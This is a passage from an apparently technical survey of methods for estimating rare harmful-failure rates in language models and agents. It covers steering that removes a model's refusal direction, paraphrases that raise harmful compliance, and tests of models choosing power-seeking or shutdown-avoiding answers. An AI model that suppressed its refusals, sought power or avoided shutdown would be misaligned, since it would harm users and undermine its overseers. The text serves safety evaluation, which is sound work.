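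They made the altered models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. Like Nazeri and colleagues, they subtracted one group's average activations from another's, but they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests instead of responses, which gives a direction that tends to go with refusing. They computed such a direction at many layers and token positions, then used 32 more requests of each kind to find the one that worked best. Removing it had to make the model comply with harmful requests without much effect on harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones. The steered model replaces every activation $h$ with

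$$\tilde h=h-\lambda\,(r\cdot h)\,r$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. At $\lambda=1$ nothing of the refusal direction remains, and at $\lambda=0$ the model is unchanged.

Strong steering produces many failures, but in wordings that the original model might hardly ever use. Angell and colleagues therefore brought the steered model closer to the original. They first mixed the two models, making each token's probability $\alpha$ times the original model's plus $1-\alpha$ times the steered model's. This keeps the factor for each token below $1/\alpha$. They also had the mixed model write only the first $t$ tokens and the original model complete the answer. Every token after the switch has a factor of exactly 1, so the whole weight cannot exceed $(1/\alpha)^t$. With $\alpha=0.5$, that limit is 32 for a switch after 5 tokens, compared with about $10^{30}$ for a 100-token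 answer without a switch.

The remaining task is to choose $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $t$. An ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original does. Every answer would then have a weight of exactly $p(x)$, and a single answer would be enough, but building this model requires knowing $p(x)$ already. As an approximation, Angell and colleagues generated answers with randomly chosen settings and picked the setting that minimised

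$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(y_i)\,J(y_i)\,\ln Q_{\lambda,\alpha,t}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

This favours settings that give a high probability to the failures found, especially the failures that the original model is most likely to write. Scoring a setting requires running the model once over each existing answer, without generating new ones. One setting was tuned on a tenth of the requests and then used for all of them.

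### How large the saving is

With 1,000 answers per request, the importance sampling estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

The method also worked for failures on harmless questions. One test used 20 questions that invite a model to make things up, such as one about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. Another used 20 questions that invite flattery. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

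The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one failure on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the reference showed no failures. For the remaining requests with that true probability, the reference rate would average about 1.6 in 10,000, so it is too noisy and too high to confirm an estimate at that level.

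The reference is also imprecise at higher probabilities. For 10 failures in 10,000 answers, the 95% interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. A footnote in the paper misprints the upper limit as 0.00018, which is below the lower limit. Another footnote gives the chance of at least one failure as the number of queries times the failure probability, which is 1. That product is the expected number of failures, and it is close to the chance of at least one failure only when it is small.

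Other researchers got worse results with the method. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 answers per test and averaged five repetitions.

| Type of request | Reference failure rate | Estimate | Error | Failures among the answers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 31% | 2.3% |
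| hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 44% | 1.9% |
| illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.39% |

In the first two rows, the answers drawn for importance sampling contained fewer failures than the original model's answers would have, so the method had no advantage. A single run of plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have had a typical error of about 19% on disinformation. The altered model was probably badly tuned for these prompts. The results therefore don't refute the larger savings that Angell and colleagues measured, but they suggest that an evaluator can't count on those savings without checking the tuning.

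### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues could study many more prompts because their estimates needed fewer answers per prompt. They used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, none intended to trick the model under test. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. Sampling 500 answers per paraphrase takes about 3.9 million answers for each model tested, compared with 77 million at 10,000 per paraphrase.

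The paraphrases often changed the estimated failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million in the original wording to 28% in the worst paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but ordinary sampling confirmed that much of it is real. For 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original wording and to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

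| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A low failure probability on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that failure is also unlikely when the next user asks for the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the highest failure probability among untested prompts, which requires extreme value statistics.

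Some of the lowest estimates are not credible as exact numbers. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure probability at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check. The true probability may be that low, or the altered model may have failed in a wording that Phi-4 almost never uses and missed the wordings in which Phi-4 usually fails.

### Failures that the altered model hardly ever produces

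A change to the example with texts A and B shows how importance sampling goes wrong. Suppose the original model still fails once in 10,000 answers, but text B now accounts for 90% of the failures. The altered model writes A half the time and B only once in 100,000 answers. The weight of A is then 0.00002, and the weight of B is 9.

A test of 500 answers will contain no B 99.5% of the time. The evaluator will then see about 250 failures, all with the same weight, and report a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of 4.5% of that estimate. The true probability is ten times higher. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single B adds 9/500 to the estimate, raising it to 1.8%, or 180 times the true value. The average over many tests is exactly right, but an evaluator who runs only one will almost certainly get the low estimate, and its small standard error will make it look precise.

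Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. If $r$ is the altered model's failure probability, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{y:\,J(y)=1}\frac{\big(P_F(y)-Q_F(y)\big)^2}{Q_F(y)}$$

where $P_F$ and $Q_F$ are the probabilities of each text among the failures of the original and the altered model. The term $(1-r)/r$ shrinks as the altered model fails more often. The term with $\chi^2$ is large if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. In the example these terms are about 1 and 81,000, so the true standard error is about 13 times $p$. For 500 answers from the original model it would be 4.5 times $p$. An altered model that fails half the time can thus be worse than no alteration at all.

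Statisticians usually check the weights with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which falls when a few answers dominate the estimate. For 250 failures of equal weight it is 250, the best possible result, even if the altered model misses other failures. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights cannot certify that the altered model covers failures nobody has seen. Tuning has the same limitation, since it can reward a setting only for failures that some earlier setting produced.

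This also limits how much importance sampling can improve an upper bound. Suppose the altered model made every failure at least $A$ times as likely as the original does. Then $p(x)$ could be at most $r/A$, and $n$ clean answers from the altered model would give a 95% limit of about $3/(An)$, which is $A$ times lower than the limit from plain sampling. But the evaluator would have to know that $A$ holds for every failure, including those that never appeared in the sample. Mixing guarantees only that no text becomes less likely by more than a factor of $(1/\alpha)^t$, and a limit based on that guarantee is worse than the one from plain sampling. A careful evaluator could report an estimate from importance sampling together with a confidence bound from a separate set of ordinary answers.

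Changing the definition of failure later can create the same gap. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced text above a toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same stories. At the original threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was within about 3% of the reference. At the lowest threshold, it was 58% too low because the altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. An evaluator who adopts a broader definition of failure would need to tune and sample again.

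Yang and colleagues train the altered model instead of steering it, to try to keep it close to the original. Their training rewards text related to the failure and penalises changes to the original model's token probabilities. The reward doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If an agent might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the developer could reward any delete command, since every such failure includes one. The reward may include harmless cases, but if it leaves out some kinds of failure, the penalty can't restore them.

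To know the true probabilities, Yang and colleagues used a simple event, a particular rare token appearing anywhere in a text. An ordinary run gives that token's probability at every step, even when the token isn't sampled. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an estimate that is right on average, with an error of about 1% for the rarest events. For probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method they tested was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training.

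The method is efficient but imprecise. For a typical event with a probability below one in 10 million, 95% of estimates made from 128 GPT-2 Small answers were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. A known token is also easy to reward, but nobody can write an equally exact reward for harmful advice however it is worded. In preliminary tests, errors grew as the reward became less exact.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

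Another method from 2026, called logit path extrapolation, avoids weights altogether. It needs the original model and a less safe version, such as one without the refusal direction. At each step, a program blends the scores that the two models give to every token:

$$z^{(a)}=a\,z^{\text{original}}+(1-a)\,z^{\text{less safe}}$$

This is the less safe model at $a=0$ and the original at $a=1$. The evaluator measures the failure rate at values of $a$ where failures are still common. In the published examples, once the failure rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as $a$ rose. The evaluator fits a line to the measured points and extends it to $a=1$ to estimate the original model's failure rate.

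For example, if 10 of 100 answers fail at $a=0.6$ and 1 of 100 fails at $a=0.8$, the rate has fallen tenfold, and the line reaches 0.1% at $a=1$. If 2 answers had failed at $a=0.8$, the line would reach 0.4%. The actual method uses more points, so one extra failure affects it less, but it still depends on the line staying straight beyond the measured points.

Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 runs, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 runs. The method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This shows that the method can sort prompts into riskier and safer ones, but not that its estimated probabilities were accurate, because a method that made every estimate ten times too low would have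 scored just as well.

The method also sorted prompts better than importance sampling, but the answers in that comparison came from the fully altered model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

A more basic objection is that the less safe version may fail in different ways. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file once in a million runs and wrongly overwrites one ten times in a million. If the less safe version often deletes files but almost never overwrites them, nearly all the measured failures will be deletions. Extending the line will then give an estimate of about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. Importance sampling has the same weakness, but its estimates are at least correct on average over many tests. Extrapolation would give the same wrong answer however many runs the evaluator did.

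### Working with half-finished answers

Evaluators can also leave the model as it is and spend more of their runs on promising beginnings. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes one text step by step instead of drawing each text afresh. The program cuts an existing answer at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a score $\phi$ that measures how close a text is to the rare behaviour. If all answers have the same length, the chance of keeping new version $y'$ in place of $y$ is

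$$\min\!\big(1,\;e^{\,b\,[\phi(y')-\phi(y)]}\big)$$

A version with a higher score always stays. With $b=1$, a version that scores 2 points lower stays about 14% of the time. After many steps, texts appear in proportion to $e^{b\phi(y)}P(y\mid x)$, so rare texts appear more often when $b$ is larger. A statistical procedure then combines runs at several values of $b$ to recover the original probabilities.

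Dorman and colleagues estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produced text that was hard to read. They scored the text with a readability index that estimates a reading age from the length of words and sentences. Using about 400 million tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could detect with the same number of tokens. For the rarest texts, however, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

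The texts that the index rated hardest to read were nonsense. In one, a story about a rhinoceros turns into a name that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The index treats long words as difficult, so it rates such a name as advanced prose. Any search that pushes a model towards a high score will also find texts that score highly because of flaws in the measure, so evaluators have to read those texts before they trust the estimate.

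The original model writes every new ending, so its token probabilities cancel out of the rule for keeping a text. A tester therefore needs only a service that will continue a half-finished answer, not access to the weights. But the score has to rise gradually as texts get closer to the failure. If it is 0 for every harmless text and 1 for every failure, it can't guide the search until the program finds a failure by luck. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never produced the event.

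Liu and colleagues instead develop many answers in parallel. Their program, Weighted Ensemble, pauses at set points to group the half-finished answers by how likely they seem to fail, and gives each group a similar number of continuations. Suppose there are eight half-finished answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one seems likely to fail. The program makes four copies of that one, each with a weight of 1/32, and draws four from the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. The copies then continue differently because the model samples at random. Adding up the weights of the answers that fail gives an estimate of the probability of failure that is right on average, even if the program groups the answers badly.

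The program's estimates are most precise when it groups early beginnings by the model's internal activations and later ones by the judge's score. This version had errors of 14% to 26% on the three types of harmful request in the earlier table. On a toxic-story test with a failure probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping by the judge's score alone was less efficient than plain sampling. The method can reuse its answers when the definition of failure changes, because they all come from the original model. With the lowered toxicity threshold, the estimates from versions that used activations were within about 2% of the reference.

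### Reasoning, conversations and judges

These experiments used models of at most about 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and covered only single answers to single prompts. Angell and colleagues show how their formula would extend to models that reason before they answer. The judge would read only the answer, but the weight would have to cover the reasoning too. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a difference of 0.1% per token compounds to a weight of about 22,000. Switching back to the original model early would prevent this, but the altered opening might then have little influence on an answer that comes thousands of tokens later. Angell and colleagues did not test either case.

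For a conversation, the evaluator also needs to know what the user would say next. Angell and colleagues suggest using a simulated user, and they multiply the weights of all the model's turns. The estimate would apply to conversations with the simulated user, but real people may respond differently.

The judge's errors still affect the result when failures are made more common in the test, because importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including false alarms. Refusals are more common in the original model than in the altered one, so a refusal usually has a weight above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal with a weight of 2 among 500 answers, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000. As with plain sampling, people can remove false alarms by reading the flagged answers,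 ideally starting with those that have the largest weights.

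## Can a small test forecast behaviour on prompts nobody tested?

Importance sampling and related methods measure how often a model fails on prompts that the evaluator already has. After release, users will send millions of others, and a few of these may be far more dangerous than anything in the test. Suppose a product receives a million different prompts, and the model fails 64% of the time on one of them and once in a billion times on each of the rest. If the model answers each prompt once, the expected number of failures is 0.64 from the bad prompt and 0.001 from all the others combined. A test of 1,000 prompts chosen at random from the million would miss the bad one 99.9% of the time.

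Evaluators can use the worst prompts in a test to forecast how bad the worst untested prompts will be. They can also train a second model to predict whether the first model will succeed on each new prompt.

### A line through the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution $D$. They forecast the top-$1/n$ failure probability $Q(n)$, the level that one prompt in $n$ reaches:

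$$P_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)\ge Q(n)\big]=\frac1n$$

Among $n$ prompts, about one should reach this level, so $Q(n)$ is roughly the failure probability of the worst prompt. The method first converts each failure probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, 1% has −1.53, and one in 10 billion has −3.14. The score has no upper limit, so a line that keeps rising never forecasts a probability above 1.

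Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line, $\ln S=a\psi+b$ with $a$ negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they set $S=1/n$, so that $-\ln n=a\psi+b$ and

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

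They print $b$ with the opposite sign, which looks like a slip. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the formula with the sign used here.

For example, suppose that $a=-2$ and that the line gives a failure probability of 1.1% for the worst of 1,000 prompts, which is a score of −1.51. Going to 100,000 prompts raises $\ln n$ by 4.61 and the score by half that, to 0.80, which is a failure probability of about 64%. The forecast is sensitive to the slope, since $a=-3$ would give 38% and $a=-1.5$ would give 81%.

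The line also shows why the method needs precise measurements of small probabilities. In the example with $a=-2$, the tenth-worst of the 1,000 prompts would fail only about six times in ten million attempts. Plain sampling could hardly measure a probability that small, so the evaluator has to calculate it or estimate it by importance sampling.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that its estimators use only the small part of the data that is relevant for extrapolation. A central theorem says that, for many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a location $\mu$ and a scale $\beta$, and far above $\mu$ its tail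 is

$$S(\psi)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

This is the straight line above, with $a=-1/\beta$ and $b=\mu/\beta$. The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies to a given model. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching more prompts for a bad one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the straight line, but only tests can show whether the line fits.

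### Three forecasts from one line

The same line can answer different questions about a deployment. Its intercept in the example is $b=-9.92$, which gives these forecasts:

| Forecast | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst of 100,000 prompts | 64% |
| Share of prompts that fail more than half the time | 1 in 42,000 |
| Chance of any failure in 100,000 prompts, one answer each | over 99.9% |

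The second value is $S$ at the score for 50%. For the third, averaging the failure probability along the line gives a rate of about 1 in 10,000, or ten expected failures in 100,000 answers. With one answer per prompt, the test of 1,000 prompts would have had only a 9% chance of showing a failure. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt has a high failure probability.

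### How accurate the forecasts were

Their main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous biological and chemical substances. For each question, a model without safety restrictions wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer without mentioning it. The researchers fitted the line to tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and made forecasts for sets of 10,000 or more. They compared these forecasts with those from a baseline that assumes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. The table shows the average error in the logarithm of each forecast.

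| Forecast | Line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of any failure | 1.29 | 2.52 |

The logarithms appear to be base 10, because some of the paper's average log errors are smaller than the matching errors in plain probability, which is impossible with natural logarithms. If so, an average error of 1.67 is a factor of about 47. Since 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

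Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety. The line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. Larger tests reduced the line's average error, from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. In their plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues report a better result, with 86% of forecasts from about 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten of the actual value. But a pool of 100,000 prompts contains only one separate set of 90,000, so all the forecasts for each question had the same target.

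In these tests, a failure meant producing one fixed sentence that answered the question. Most of the evidence for the method therefore uses a single wording as a proxy for harmful answers in any wording.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted a sampled answer as a failure if it contained a keyword from the correct instructions. It used 10,000 prompts, with 100 or 500 answers to each. The line's forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were off by an average of 12 percentage points according to the paper's appendix and 17 according to its main text. Using the highest probability in the test as the forecast gave an error of 29 points. When the worst prompt in the test failed less than half the time but the worst in the larger set failed more than half the time, the line correctly predicted a rate above half in 75% of cases.

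### Power-seeking and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also studied system prompts, the standing instructions developers use to adapt a model to a product. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 of them, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the same model 107 questions, each with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the bad answer under any system prompt.

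The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But a forecast is most useful when no system prompt in the test has made the bad answer more likely than the alternative. In those cases the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the baseline. The questions were synthetic, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

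The last experiment tested whether forecasts could guide how a red team spends a fixed budget, either on many prompts from a cheap model or on fewer from a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts correctly predicted which option would find the worse prompt in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They tended to be slightly too high, and increasingly so over longer extrapolations.

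### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of such a forecast into parts. One part comes from chance in which prompts the test includes. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average, which is consistent with the overestimates in the red-teaming experiment. Another part comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they level off.

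The most dangerous error comes from a kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to answer a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about 100. The line fitted to the test scores describes only the kinds of prompt in the test, and those scores may give no sign that another kind exists.

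Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

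This is a harsher test than Jones and colleagues' own, because it uses only 44 prompts and the factors describe each model's worst case. In a separate analysis of one small model, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and close to right with 5,000. With 25,000 they were too high, but that test drew 250,000 prompts from a pool of about 121,000, so many were repeats.

Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users send a different mix of prompts or when attackers adapt. An attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the model's reply is not drawing at random from $D$, and may reach a very bad prompt in far fewer than $n$ attempts. Evaluators can add a margin if they can put an upper bound on how much more common risky prompts are in use than in the test. If prompts at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common, evaluators can forecast for ten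 times as many prompts, which raises the worst-prompt forecast in the earlier example from 64% to 87%. But they would have to justify the factor of ten for prompts that nobody has seen.

The experiments also extrapolated over at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion user prompts would require six. Angell and colleagues' forecast for untested paraphrases extended much less far, from 30% of their set to the other 70%. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when real prompts can show whether the extrapolated line still fits. They leave error margins to later work, so a certificate could give such a forecast only as an estimate.

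### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to be easier to forecast, because a better forecasting formula won't help if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, use the model's scores on the test to forecast its scores in the mock deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. A further rule discourages the model from becoming more predictable by failing more often.

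They tried this on a game in which a small model must not reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so the small tests usually contained none, while the mock deployments usually contained at least one. On new passwords, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also made the model far less likely to reveal the password on the worst prompt.

The first attempt on real toxic prompts improved the forecasts, but the models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked no longer gave usable replies to ordinary prompts. Most of the replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version kept one small model working normally, cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

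Training against a score can also make the score less informative. A model trained not to begin its reply with the password might reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in the password game by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

### Predicting the result on each prompt

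An operator may want to know whether a system is likely to fail on a prompt that has just arrived. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced assessors for this purpose in 2022. An assessor is a separate model, trained on another system's test results, that estimates that system's chance of success on a given task before the system runs. If the chance is low, the operator can refuse the task or send it to a person.

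*100 instances is all you need* (2024) traces the idea to a call for "predictable AI" and for putting predictability ahead of better average performance in risky uses. It also describes an early study in which a small language model identified almost half of a larger model's failures before the larger model ran. The usefulness of this depends on how many successful answers the small model would also have blocked.

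Even a perfect assessor could give only a prompt's failure probability $p(x)$, not the result of a single random draw.

Performance on unfamiliar tasks is harder to predict. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that assessors typically do poorly on data unlike their training data. They propose describing every question by what it demands. Their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale.

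Testing a model on questions rated this way shows its ability level on each scale. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it has level 2 on the second scale and the question demands level 4. The actual assessor is trained on the ratings and past results, and also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess.

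In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. They report that their assessor predicted success better than assessors based on numerical representations of the text or on a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) shows the size of the drop on unfamiliar tasks more clearly. It predicts whether a model will write a correct program, using several predictors that include a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The table gives the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The last column gives results for a programming language absent from the probe's training data.

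| Model | What the probe has seen | Familiar language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | problem only | 0.891 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | problem and program | 0.895 | 0.795 |
| gpt-oss-20b | problem only | 0.720 | 0.669 |
| gpt-oss-20b | problem and program | 0.864 | 0.673 |

For Qwen, the probe predicted success almost as well before the model wrote any code as afterwards, but it did so by detecting which problems were difficult. When its predictions were based only on the problem, it scored close to 0.5 for both models at comparing several programs written for the same problem. For gpt-oss, including the program helped considerably in a familiar language but hardly at all in a new one.

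These studies predict whether a model can do a task. Many safety failures depend on whether the model will do something it can do but should refuse, and a difficulty scale may not measure that. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that scores language models together with their assessors on familiar and unfamiliar data. It also covers only task success so far, although its framework could include safety tests.

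Rare failures cause a further problem, because they give an assessor few examples to learn from. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, and an assessor flags 90% of those prompts and 1% of the others. In 10,000 prompts, it would flag about 101, of which about one would cause a failure. An operator could still accept this, since blocking about 1% of requests would prevent 90% of failures. But those rates would hold only for prompts like those the assessor was tested on, and attackers who can keep trying would look for prompts it rates as safe.

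## When do measured rates fail to hold in real use?

A failure rate measured before release carries over to real use only if the model receives the same kinds of request, with the same tools and instructions, and behaves the same way as it did in the test. These conditions are harder to meet with AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds, and it may take thousands of steps to finish a task.

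### How one token changes a whole run

*The Token Not Taken* describes an agent as a loop. At round $r$ the system has a state $S_r$, which includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, the tools and the current contents of databases and files. The model writes an output $Y_r$ from this state, a program turns it into an action $A_r$, and the outside world returns an observation $O_r$. All of this becomes part of the state for the next round.

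The paper's example is a customer support agent handling a refund request. In a toy calculation at temperature 1, the next token has a 64% chance of starting an order lookup, a 20% chance of passing the case to a person, a 14% chance of asking the customer a question and a 2% chance of denying the request. Suppose two runs with the same weights and the same request diverge at this one random draw, so that one samples the lookup and the other samples the denial. In the first run, the model reads in the database that the parcel never arrived, and the customer gets a refund. In the second, the customer complains, and the model has to continue a conversation in which it has already refused.

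For an agent, the judge therefore has to assess a whole run, including its effects on the outside world. The probability of a run is

$$P(\text{run})=\prod_r P(Y_r\mid S_r)\;P(O_r\mid A_r,E_r)$$

where $E_r$ is the condition of the outside world at round $r$. An evaluator with the weights can compute the first factor in each round but not the second, which depends on databases, websites and other people. The second factor cancels out of the weights in importance sampling, because the altered model faces the same world as the original. But the evaluator still needs a world for the agent to act in.

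*The Token Not Taken* points out that a fixed seed can't keep a webpage unchanged or prevent a service from timing out. The paper suggests replaying recorded tool outputs or using snapshots of the environment. Recordings work until the agent does something new. If the agent looked up an order in the original run but searches the customer's emails in the new one, there is no recorded reply, so the evaluator has to run real software or simulate the answer.

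### Failure over many steps

Suppose that each step of an agent's task has a 0.1% chance of failure. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

If each step of a task has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over 100 steps and more than 99.99% over 10,000. A small error rate can therefore matter in a long task, but real steps are not independent, so the true chance can be very different.

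Imagine that an agent misunderstands its permissions on 1% of tasks and then fails on 10% of steps, while on other tasks it never fails. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of runs contain a failure. Now imagine an agent that makes exactly one bad move in every run of 1,000 steps, at a random point. The average is again 0.1% per step, and every run fails. The failure rate per step is therefore not enough to work out the failure rate per run, which could be anything from 0.1% to 100%. Evaluators have to count whole runs, or else measure how the risk at each step depends on what came before. If $h_t$ is the chance that the first failure happens at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, then

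$$P(\text{run fails})=1-\prod_t(1-h_t)$$

holds for any kind of dependence. The simple calculation assumes that every $h_t$ is the same.

The risk can grow during a run because a mistaken assumption stays in the context and can lead to further mistakes. But agents also reduce the risk, since they often notice that something went wrong, for instance because a program returns an error message, and try again. If the agent in the first calculation repaired 99% of its mistakes before they did any harm, the chance of a harmful failure in 1,000 steps would fall from 63% to about 1%.

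Recent results suggest that agents can recover very effectively from their mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked models to take control of part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. Suppose that the model itself wrote only 1% of those tokens and that each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the run for good. Fewer than one run in 1,000 would then succeed, so 12 successes in a row would be practically impossible. The agent must therefore have recovered from almost all of its mistakes.

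Twelve successes are a small sample, so the lower bound of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is only about 74%. The time per run also varied widely. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median, so a reliable result doesn't mean the agent reaches it in a predictable way.

### Estimating rare success from milestones

When an agent almost never completes a task, evaluators can divide the task into stages and measure the success rate of each separately. If there are four stages and the agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. A few hundred runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate, while evaluators would need tens of thousands of full runs to see even a few successes.

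Multiplying the milestone probabilities gives a valid estimate only if every successful run passes through all the milestones. The chance of reaching each milestone must also depend only on having reached the previous one. If an agent finds a shortcut that skips a milestone, the estimate will be too low.

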